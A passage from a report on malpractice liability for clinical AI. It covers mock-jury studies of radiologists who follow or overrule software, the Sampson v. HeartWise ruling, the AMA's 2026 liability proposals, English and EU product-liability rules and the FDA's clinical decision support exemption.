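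Participants were more lenient when they knew these numbers. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them its false omission rate reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from half to about a third. A low rate suggests that the software rarely misses a bleed, so a juror might infer that this one was hard to see. Telling participants the false discovery rate also helped the radiologist who had dismissed a warning. If half of all warnings are false, a careful radiologist has to dismiss many of them. Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told the error rates assume AI gets everything right.

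But the overall false discovery rate can make a radiologist who overrules the software look more reckless than she was. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, published in October 2026. An AI program checked 3,856 brain scans for aneurysms, weakened sections of artery wall that bulge outwards, while radiologists read the same scans without seeing its alerts. Independent specialists then settled the disagreements. About 22 per cent of the program's alerts were false, but among the 101 alerts for aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, 46 were false, or 46 per cent. The overall rate was lower because nearly all the alerts that matched a radiologist's finding were real.

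A jury judging a radiologist who dismissed an alert would need the 46 per cent figure, because it describes the alerts on which radiologists and the software disagreed. A hospital could supply such a figure only if it logged these disagreements. The Northwell figure is approximate for this purpose, because the radiologists there never saw the alerts and might have changed their minds about some of them if they had.

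### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group returned to the brain-bleed case in a study of 282 participants, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. In one version she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

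In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had breached her duty of care when she read the scan once, and 53 per cent when she read it twice. The first figure is close to the 72.9 per cent in the earlier experiment, which is some evidence that the penalty was not due to chance. The second is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist who had no AI, though comparisons across separate groups of participants are rough.

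The jurors may have valued the second reading itself or the fact that she had formed a view before seeing the warning. The two versions differed in both respects, and the researchers didn't explore why jurors preferred one. They also didn't test whether a second reading catches more bleeds. In this case it caught nothing, but jurors still judged the radiologist more favorably. AJMC (2026), the news service of a journal on managed care, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

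Reading every scan twice also takes time. A hospital could ask for a second reading only when the radiologist and the software disagree, but she would still have to read every scan before seeing the software's result.

### Following advice as protection

An earlier experiment dealt with treatment, where a doctor can harm the patient by either accepting or rejecting the software's advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen had argued in 2019 that because the law favours standard care, doctors would risk liability by following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this argument on a representative sample of American adults in March 2020.

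Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

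*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American adults and added German adults and German doctors. The paper came out in September 2026, but the participants answered in 2023 and 2024. The table shows their average ratings. A higher number means that they found the decision more reasonable.

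| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

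In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when she followed the AI's advice than when she gave the same dose against its advice, and this was true of both doses. So standard care protected the doctor, but much less if she had to reject the AI's advice to provide it. By 2023 the difference had shrunk to 0.42 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed in between, but the two studies also recruited through different companies and worded the question slightly differently.

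The German doctors' views are relevant because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Judges in England also hear clinical negligence claims without a jury. The 248 doctors were more lenient than the lay participants, but they too considered rejecting the AI's advice to give standard care less reasonable than accepting it. When the doctor in the scenario gave the standard dose, the AI's advice made no clear difference to their ratings. When she gave the unusual dose, they rated her 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the effect, though these doctors worked at university hospitals and may have had little experience as expert witnesses.

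### Why the blame falls on the doctor

The software's maker and the hospital that bought it also had a part in these decisions. Yet people consistently regard physicians as more liable than software makers, hospitals or regulators, according to research cited by Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors in a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*. They attribute this to people seeing the person who operates a technology as controlling it. As a result, they write in a passage quoted by Bettelheim, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

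The doctor has control in one sense, because she can refuse to sign, but she often has no way of telling when she should. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that Myers often hears doctors complain that the software is sometimes right and sometimes wrong "and I don't know when or why". A doctor can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, and the public tends to hold her responsible for both. Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to take on more of the burden by tracking outcomes, sharing the results with doctors and letting them practise with the software in simulations.

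*From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often assign responsibility to developers and institutions. But in a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

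### Why agreeing becomes the safer choice

Suppose the software flags 100 chest scans for possible cancer. A radiologist examines them carefully and believes that all 100 are normal, and she is right about 95. If she agrees with the software, the 5 cancers are found, but 95 people have needless follow-up tests. Overruling it spares those people the tests but misses the 5 cancers. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless recall, as assumed earlier, she needs to be right nine times in ten to justify overruling the software. She is right 95 times in 100, so her patients would do better on the whole if she overruled it.

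Her own legal position is different. The 95 patients she was right about have no reason to sue, so any lawsuit will come from among the other 5, where the software was right and she was wrong. If she agrees with the software instead, she is unlikely to be sued over an unnecessary scan. In terms of Learned Hand's formula, patients and whoever pays for their care bear the burden of the precaution, while she would have to answer for the loss. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says these incentives push radiologists not to disagree with AI. Bernstein expects them to order more follow-up scans to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive medicine.

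In radiology, legal risk mostly discourages doctors from overruling a warning. If the software passes a scan as normal but the radiologist sees something suspicious, she can order another test at little legal risk. But in treatment decisions like the one in Tobia and colleagues' experiment, either dose can harm the patient, so the doctor benefits from the software's support whichever she chooses.

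American radiology malpractice claims from 2010 to 2025 led to average payments of about $344,000, and 71 per cent of the claims concerned diagnostic errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over half said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer would presumably look for them.

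None of this proves that doctors give in to the pressure, and the closest experiment is partly evidence that they don't. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 Chinese doctors diagnose ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from a version of ChatGPT. One group read that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw prompts about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and a control group got no statement about responsibility.

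Doctors with full responsibility agreed with the AI less often than doctors who shared responsibility. If responsibility by itself produced defensive agreement, they would have agreed more often. Doctors with full responsibility and those in the control group were both about 60 per cent accurate, while doctors who saw prompts when they disagreed with the AI reached 72 per cent.

These results are tentative because each group had only 24 doctors. They also don't quite test the effect of a lawsuit, because nobody told the doctors that a mistake would count more heavily against them if they had rejected the AI's advice. A doctor who expects to answer equally for every mistake has reason to be careful, but one who expects harsher treatment for mistakes made after rejecting the AI's advice also has reason to agree with it.

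### What short scenarios leave out

The participants in these experiments read a short description on their own and answered straight away. In a real trial, experts for each side would explain what a competent doctor does. The defence expert could tell the jury how often the software raises false alarms, and the patient's expert could point to the bleed on the scan. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. Expert evidence could therefore make the penalty smaller or larger.

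Individual reactions to a case summary may not predict the verdict, because real jurors challenge each other and change their minds. National Law Review's *AI in the Jury Box* makes this point about juries simulated by chatbots, but it also applies to surveys of people. Discussion might correct the assumption that AI is always right. It could also turn a moderate difference between individuals into a large one between verdicts. If 72.9 per cent of people would side against a radiologist, about 92 per cent of randomly chosen twelve-person juries would start with a majority against her, compared with about 39 per cent if people were evenly split.

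Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, but in a real case the defence might argue that the patient would have been injured anyway. They also excluded nearly half of the Americans they recruited for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, so the results come from the more careful readers.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury because the parties settle. Tobia and colleagues point out that the experiments may still be relevant to settled claims, because each side bargains based on what a jury would probably do. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors choose treatments by predicting how a court would judge them, and suggest that the law may influence doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' risk management.

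## The HeartWise death and the dispute over who should pay

The mock jurors judged a single doctor, but in a real case the injured patient's lawyer will usually look for others to sue, including the clinic and the company that made the software. Alicia Sampson sued all of them in Alabama after her husband Josh died at 29. Seventeen days before his death, a nurse practitioner at his clinic had gone through a software report with him and agreed that he was healthy. FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* and Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduce the opinion that Justice Mendheim wrote for the Alabama Supreme Court, which released it on 26 May 2023.

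### A heart marked "normal"

The clinic, Isaac Health, belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. They had licensed a heart-screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company based in Austin, Texas. Clinic staff performed the tests and sent the numerical results to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into the company's software. The software compared the numbers with fixed rules that a doctor at the University of Minnesota had developed, and marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". The report then went back to the clinic for the doctor and the patient to read, without an independent doctor reviewing it first. HeartWise's representative testified that the company did not practise medicine.

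Josh Sampson went to the clinic in August 2015. His father had died the previous December, aged 56, of a congenital defect called right ventricular dysplasia, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic's sonographer used ultrasound to measure his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and the software put the measurements in the normal range. Dr Saylor reviewed the report and personally interpreted Sampson's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But he testified that "no one interpreted the [ultrasound] film" before Sampson died, and he did not believe anyone had sent the images to Austin.

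In September the nurse practitioner discussed the report with Sampson and his mother. It advised him to follow up on his weight, diet, smoking, sleep and anxiety. According to his mother, he asked whether this meant that he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. On 5 October he collapsed at home during a construction project and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he had an irregular heartbeat caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease in which the heart muscle thickens.

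Unlike the screening radiologist, Sampson's doctors could have followed their software's reasoning, because its rules were fixed. A cardiologist could also have looked at the film. The court's opinion mentions no measured error rate, so it is doubtful that the software had performance authority. The clinic seems to have treated "normal" as if somebody qualified had examined the heart. The report's layout may have made this easier. It had a note next to the electrocardiogram result that a medical provider had interpreted it. The court quotes no such note for the ultrasound, and few patients would notice that one was missing.

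HeartWise told the court that its programme was like an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the HeartWise report gave the doctor a conclusion about an image that nobody had read, rather than an image to interpret herself.

### What the court decided

Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud and negligence, and both doctors of negligence. Four days before the trial was due to start, the trial court granted summary judgment to all of them, deciding the case in their favor without a trial, and she appealed.

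Under Alabama law, fraud and negligence were alternative grounds for a single wrongful death claim. Alabama allows only punitive damages in such cases, so a jury sets the amount to punish the wrongdoer, not to compensate the family.

The Supreme Court revived the negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors for a procedural reason. The defendants had asked for judgment only on the fraud claim, so the trial court should not have decided the negligence claim too. Two justices dissented because they thought Alicia Sampson should first have asked the trial court to correct its mistake. The ruling did not decide whether the doctors had been careless, and Sampson's own experts disagreed about part of that question. Her family-medicine expert thought the electrocardiogram was readable and normal, while her cardiologist thought it was so poor that he would have asked for another.

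The court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise. To prove fraud in Alabama, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant made a false statement about an important fact, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Sampson's mother remembered looking at HeartWise's website with him after his sister, a nurse, had recommended the programme, but she also said he would have gone on his sister's recommendation anyway. The court found her testimony somewhat contradictory but good enough to put before a jury. One justice disagreed, pointing out that on the clinic's form Sampson had named his sister as his source and left the "internet" box blank. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or contributed to his death, because HeartWise had not raised either point at trial. The fraud claim against the clinic failed. It concerned a sign and brochures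 in the waiting room, which Sampson saw only when he had already come for the tests.

HeartWise did win on negligence. Bettelheim wrote in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (November 2026) that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence was important, but it was only part of the first of several reasons the court gave.

Under the licence, HeartWise had to provide the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the clinic kept the final say over patients' care. The court accepted that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated accurate data entry and accurate rules as HeartWise's responsibility. But Alicia Sampson accused the company of failing to diagnose her husband, misreading his scans and neglecting to refer him to a specialist. Those tasks belonged to the doctors,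 and she had not alleged any mistake in the data entry or the rules.

She also had no evidence that HeartWise had done its part badly. None of her experts testified that the software should have flagged a heart problem from the measurements it received. Her cardiologist said that HeartWise had built the programme for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a man of 29 through it. He added that he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal her lawyers argued that the company had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not made that claim and her experts had not supported it.

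Finally, the court reasoned that the mistakes she described were in medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute covers, and both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise. The table lists where the error could have been and what became of each possibility.

| Possible error | Whose task it was | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers typed into the software | HeartWise | Not in the complaint, no evidence |
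| Wrong limits for "normal" | HeartWise | Not in the complaint, no evidence |
| Badly designed set of tests | HeartWise | Raised on appeal, but not in the complaint |
| Misleading advertising on the website | HeartWise | Revived as fraud |
| Ultrasound film left unread | Clinic and doctors | Part of the revived negligence claim |
| No referral to a cardiologist | Clinic and doctors | Part of the revived negligence claim |

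The licence settled who had which job, but Bettelheim's sentence makes it sound as though it protected HeartWise from liability. If an expert had been willing to say that the software's limits for "normal" were wrong, Alicia Sampson might have had a claim that the licence could not defeat. HeartWise could also still be held liable for fraud, because that claim went back to the trial court.

The court's last reason is more worrying for future patients. If every diagnostic mistake counts as medical care, and a software company is not a health-care provider, then a company whose program makes the diagnosis may fall outside both the malpractice statute and ordinary negligence. The court did not need this reason, because it had already rejected the claim on other grounds. A later court could limit the reasoning to complaints like this one, which blamed a software company for things doctors had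 failed to do.

### How liability reaches a software maker, or misses it

One route is a negligence claim, for which Alicia Sampson's lawyers relied on an Alabama case about a vending machine that electrocuted a child in a hotel. The court let a jury decide whether the distributor was liable, because there was evidence that it had promised the hotel to keep the machine safe, and a company that takes on such a duty also owes it to other people whom a breach could foreseeably injure. A software maker that promises a clinic accurate reports could likewise owe a duty of care to patients. Its carelessness would be hard to prove, since the rules, the test results and the engineers' discussions are all inside the company.

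Product liability avoids some of this difficulty, because the patient can argue instead that the design was unsafe or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. Alicia Sampson could have argued that HeartWise would have been safer if it had refused to mark an ultrasound "normal" until a doctor had entered a reading of the film, but she did not bring such a claim. American courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product.

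In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs did attack the software's design. A patient had suffered brain damage after an operation in a Virginia hospital, and they argued that Cerner's software for entering doctors' orders had contributed by mishandling an order to monitor the patient's oxygen. The federal trial court ruled for Cerner, but in 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit revived the claim, so the case could continue. A doctor had the final say over that order too, but this did not end the case against Cerner. Unlike Alicia Sampson, the plaintiffs in *Lowe* could identify something specific the software did and explain how it had misled a competent user.

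A maker may also rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts developed mainly for prescription drugs and medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who will use its product, but under this doctrine a drug company meets that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can decide whether the risk is worth taking. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

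The doctrine makes sense when the doctor can act on the warning. If a company warns that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, she can test the patient's kidneys. If it warns that its software misses one cancer in ten, she still does not know which of her patients has a cancer it missed. A warning that the company has not tested the software on anyone under 40 is more like the kidney warning, because she can check the patient's age. By that standard, HeartWise would have helped the Albertville doctors more by telling them it had built the programme for people in their fifties than by reminding them to use their medical judgment.

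The Alabama court did not rely on the doctrine, which would have fit HeartWise poorly because the company advertised directly to patients, and both patients and their doctors received its report. New Jersey's Supreme Court made an exception to the doctrine in 1999 for drugs advertised to consumers, though few other states have followed. Similarly, the fraud claim against HeartWise survived because it concerned what the company had told patients directly.

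Contracts can also change who pays through an *indemnity clause*, in which one party promises to reimburse another for the cost of claims. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the software maker 70 per cent responsible and the clinic 30 per cent. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the maker, it must pay the maker's $700,000 as well as its own $300,000. The patient gets the same amount either way, as long as the clinic has the money. But the maker, which could have fixed the software, no longer loses money by leaving it as it is. The clinic's insurer may also refuse to cover the maker's share, because malpractice policies often exclude liability that a doctor took on only by contract.

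Some doctors have begun to notice the liability terms they are signing. A contributor to KevinMD (2026), a website for doctors' opinion pieces, complains about terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. The writer thinks a company could get away with disclaiming all liability when its software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. The writer calls on companies to define what their product is for, make clear claims about its performance and indemnify the doctors who use it. The writer also advises investors to ask how a company divides liability between itself and the prescribing clinician, reasoning that founders with an answer have thought about how their product might fail.

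### The doctors' proposal

In autumn 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, produced its own three-step plan. It had taken the same general position in 2025, when it told the federal government that it wanted liability for AI "appropriately apportioned" and doctors' liability for AI errors limited.

On 13 October the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". This comes close to accepting performance authority as a reason to let software act. Under the framework, each participant's share of accountability depends on its authority, its control, what it knew about the risks and whether it could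 have prevented the harm. The framework is not binding, but according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the AMA says that the framework's questions will guide its work on liability.

Applied to the HeartWise case, those tests give a more even result than the court's ruling on negligence. The clinic had authority over the patient's care, knew his age and family history, and could have sent him to a cardiologist. HeartWise controlled the rules and the wording of the report, and could have stated on every report whether a doctor had looked at the images. Both could easily have prevented the harm, which suggests that both should pay something, though the tests do not show how much.

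On 29 October, the AMA released a second framework, on liability (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It splits responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument: doctors should not have to act as the safeguard between the software and the patient when so much of its development and deployment is beyond their control.

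On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further, adopting a policy of campaigning for new laws. Bettelheim reports that these would protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy also covers doctors who choose not to use a tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

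There is a good argument for protecting doctors who decline software's advice, since jurors who penalize doctors for overruling a warning, as the mock jurors did, give them a reason to agree with software when they shouldn't. But the AMA's remedy seems too broad, because it would also protect a doctor who dismisses a correct warning without looking at the scan. It would be enough to establish that overruling software is not by itself evidence of carelessness, and to judge the doctor by the ordinary standard of care.

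The two protections also combine oddly, because together they cover a doctor whether or not she follows the software. Whether she is still responsible for anything depends on what it means to use a tool "as intended". If the maker intends the doctor to examine the patient and think about the result, a doctor who merely copies it has misused the tool and loses her protection. Under this reading, the Albertville doctors would probably have had no protection, since doctors were expected to interpret HeartWise's results and nobody had interpreted the film. Makers would therefore have a strong incentive to write demanding instructions, and the doctor could be as responsible as she was without the protections.

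The greatest weakness is that some injured patients could go uncompensated. The AMA wants makers to be liable for *defective* products, but software that performs exactly as well as its maker promised will still miss some cancers, and it is doubtful that each miss is a defect. If the law protects the doctor and the patient cannot prove a defect, nobody pays. Compulsory insurance does not solve this, because an insurer pays only when the company it insures is liable.

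Others have made the opposite objection. In an undated Law360 report, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld complained that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards made doctors solely liable for harm from these tools. He preferred that responsibility fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health lawyer at Harvard, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. KFF reports that the federation convened a new working group in October 2026 to revisit the subject and develop recommendations for the boards that discipline doctors.

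Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. According to Bettelheim, they say that flaws are hard to find because so many of the systems are black boxes. That is a reason not to expect a hospital to repair a model, but it is a poor excuse for not measuring the model's performance. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) mentions a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. The researchers could find this out without seeing inside the model, by comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. Models also perform differently from one hospital to another, so often only the hospital can find out how well a model works on its own patients.

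Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its present methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Monitoring rules also affect liability, because a patient who has to prove that a product was defective needs data on how it performed after it went on sale.

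A law that protects doctors' independence can conflict with the AMA's plan. In 2026, California enacted one that, according to KFF, requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. The law helps a doctor resist an administrator who wants her to follow the software, but it also helps the maker and the hospital argue, if a patient sues, that the decision was always hers.

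### English law and the "liability sink"

British doctors have a similar worry. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, took up the idea of a "liability sink" in a June 2026 report. A doctor who signs off on software's recommendations could absorb the cost of mistakes that developers and hospitals made, much as a heat sink absorbs heat that other parts of a machine generate.

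How well this describes England depends on whether one means money or blame. An NHS doctor's employer usually pays for her negligence with public money. The hospital trust can then try to recover some of it from the developer, but it has to show that the developer was also liable to the patient, and the terms on which it bought the software may limit what it gets back. A doctor in private practice is more exposed because she often has no employer to pay for her. The doctor remains accountable whoever pays.

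The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 does little to change this, because it was meant to explain the existing law, not reform it. Under the law it describes, whoever was negligent pays, and the patient has to prove the negligence. Doctors can complain that they may be negligent both for using a tool badly and for not using it. But patients have the more serious complaint, because they may get no compensation if the doctor reasonably relied on a well-tested tool.

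### The European Union's new rules

The European Union is making it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even if the software runs only on a company's own servers. Cognizant notes that drug and device companies that build AI into their products, apps or patient-support programmes count as manufacturers and are liable as such. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can generally claim against the company that imported the product.

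The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. This can still be very hard to show for a complex system, so the directive helps her in two ways. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even with that evidence, she needs to show only that a defect, or its connection to her injury, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. It cannot exclude its liability to her by contract.

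If Josh Sampson had used the programme in Europe under these rules, his widow could have asked for the software's limits for "normal" and the evidence behind them, which would have helped with the weakest part of her negligence claim. She would not have needed to prove that he had read the website, because a court would ask what safety the public could expect from a product presented that way. She could have argued that people do not expect software to call a heart normal when nobody has looked at the film. But her own cardiologist blamed the clinic, and that would still have been a problem for her. The directive would not have helped her against the clinic either, because it covers products and leaves doctors' services to each country's negligence law.

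While the EU was drafting the directive, industry groups objected that the presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is easier to address, since a court can restrict who sees the documents. The objection about the burden of proof has some merit, because a claimant who needs to show only that a defect is likely may win some cases in which there was none. But the maker has the logs and the test results, so it is in a much better position to show that its product worked.

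### Paying for the errors that remain

Even the directive may not cover the mistakes that a good system makes at its normal rate. If most doctors miss 3 per cent of cancers and a company discloses that its software misses 2 per cent, people may not be entitled to expect anything better. A court could then find that the software was not defective even though it missed a patient's cancer, and the patient would have no claim against the company.

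A legislature could close the gap by making the maker pay for every miss, as some makers of autonomous systems have offered to do. Makers can reasonably object to being forced to do this, as a calculation with invented error rates shows. Suppose software reads 100,000 scans and misses 20 cancers, where radiologists working alone would have missed 30. Suppose also that patients could prove carelessness in a third of the radiologists' misses, and that each successful claim costs $344,000, roughly the average payment in American radiology claims.

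| | Radiologists alone, paying only for careless misses | Software, paying for every miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30 | 20 |
| Patients compensated | 10 | 20 |
| Patients left uncompensated | 20 | 0 |
| Total compensation | $3.44 million | $6.88 million |
| Compensation per scan | about $34 | about $69 |

The software harms a third fewer patients, but its maker pays twice as much as the radiologists' insurers did. If the maker raises its price to cover this, a hospital that looks only at its own costs has a reason to keep the less accurate method. The extra money compensates patients who would otherwise have borne the loss themselves. The problem is that the law would make the maker pay for a kind of harm that patients must bear themselves when a doctor causes it.

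Treating both alike would remove that distortion. New Zealand already uses a public fund to compensate many injuries from medical treatment, without requiring patients to prove fault. Such a fund would pay the same for a missed cancer whether a radiologist or a program had missed it, and nobody would have to establish who could have checked what. It would also weaken the financial pressure on doctors and makers to be careful. The fund could restore some of that pressure by charging hospitals and makers according to how often their patients are harmed, provided that hospitals record what happens to patients after the software classifies them as healthy.

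## The American rule that doctors must be able to check the software's reasons

In the United States, medical software may not need a regulator's review if a doctor can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, exempts some clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients) from the rules for medical devices. Makers can sell exempt software without the clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may need, so the doctor who uses the software is the main check on its advice.

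### The four conditions

Software has to meet all four of the Act's conditions to be exempt. First, it must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat. This rules out the screening radiologist's software, whatever it tells her. Second, it must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a treatment guideline. Third, it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients remains a device. Fourth, its maker must intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to decide about an individual patient.

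The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January after deleting a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the fourth condition in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they disclose:

- what the software is for, who should use it, and on which patients;
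- what information it needs, how to obtain that information, and how good it has to be;
- in plain language, how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the data, the results of clinical studies, and any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies a lot;
- for each patient, the facts relevant to the recommendation and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

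The fourth condition depends on what the maker intends and hardly at all on what doctors actually do. A company can supply everything on the list to doctors who never read it. The FDA suggests only that developers may sometimes need to test whether their software is usable enough to meet the condition.

### What changed from 2022

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the word "recommendations" so strictly that software generally had to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, concludes that such software can now count as exempt. Covington, another law firm, more cautiously points out that the FDA has kept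 its interpretation of the statute and changed only what it enforces. Presumably, a later FDA could start enforcing again. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one recommendation is appropriate.

The FDA used to treat urgency as a failure of the third condition, but now considers it mainly under the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The change makes little practical difference, and software that sounds an alarm for sepsis or a stroke is still a device.

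The required disclosures have changed little since 2022, apart from more emphasis on not overloading doctors with information. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the 2022 version seemed "virtually impossible to meet" because developers couldn't tell how much they had to reveal about proprietary software. Covington complains that the new guidance is silent on AI, though it does mention AI techniques, if only as one example of a method that a maker might describe. The guidance doesn't explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the four conditions.

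### A drug alert and an opaque recommendation

Suppose a doctor prescribes propranolol, a beta-blocker, to a patient with asthma, and the software warns her not to. The FDA lists this kind of alert among its examples of exempt software, provided the doctor can review the basis for the alert. She can open the record to confirm that the patient has asthma and read the drug's label to confirm the danger. If the asthma entry is a mistake from the patient's childhood, she can overrule the alert and say why. She doesn't need to know anything about the program, because the warning follows from a rule and a fact she can look up separately.

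The FDA contrasts this with software that goes through a woman's medical record, including the findings of her latest mammogram report, and suggests what to do next. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The doctor has plenty of time, but the FDA would still regulate the software as a device because she can't tell which parts of the record it used or which variables mattered most. She also can't tell whether the developers tested it on separate data, or whether the women in those data resemble her patients. A risk score with the same gaps would also fail, but some of the FDA's other examples show that it doesn't object to risk scores as such.

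| Software | The FDA's treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a patient with asthma should not take a certain drug | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | It applies a published rule to a recorded fact |
| Heart-risk score based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement, if it meets the other conditions | A single output is clinically appropriate |
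| The same score, but for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| The same score, with genetic data added | Device | The genetic data have no established relevance |
| Follow-up advice based on undisclosed parts of the record | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram | Device | It analyses an image |

To fix the follow-up software, its maker would have to list the inputs, describe the data and report the most influential variables. None of this would let the doctor follow how the model combined the variables. She could better judge whether the software's record applied to her patient, but she might still be unable to tell whether this recommendation was right. The FDA's idea of a "basis" therefore seems to cover much less than the software's reasons. If she accepts the recommendation because the software has a good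 record, she is relying primarily on the recommendation, which the statute says should not be the intention.

### When a doctor can judge the basis

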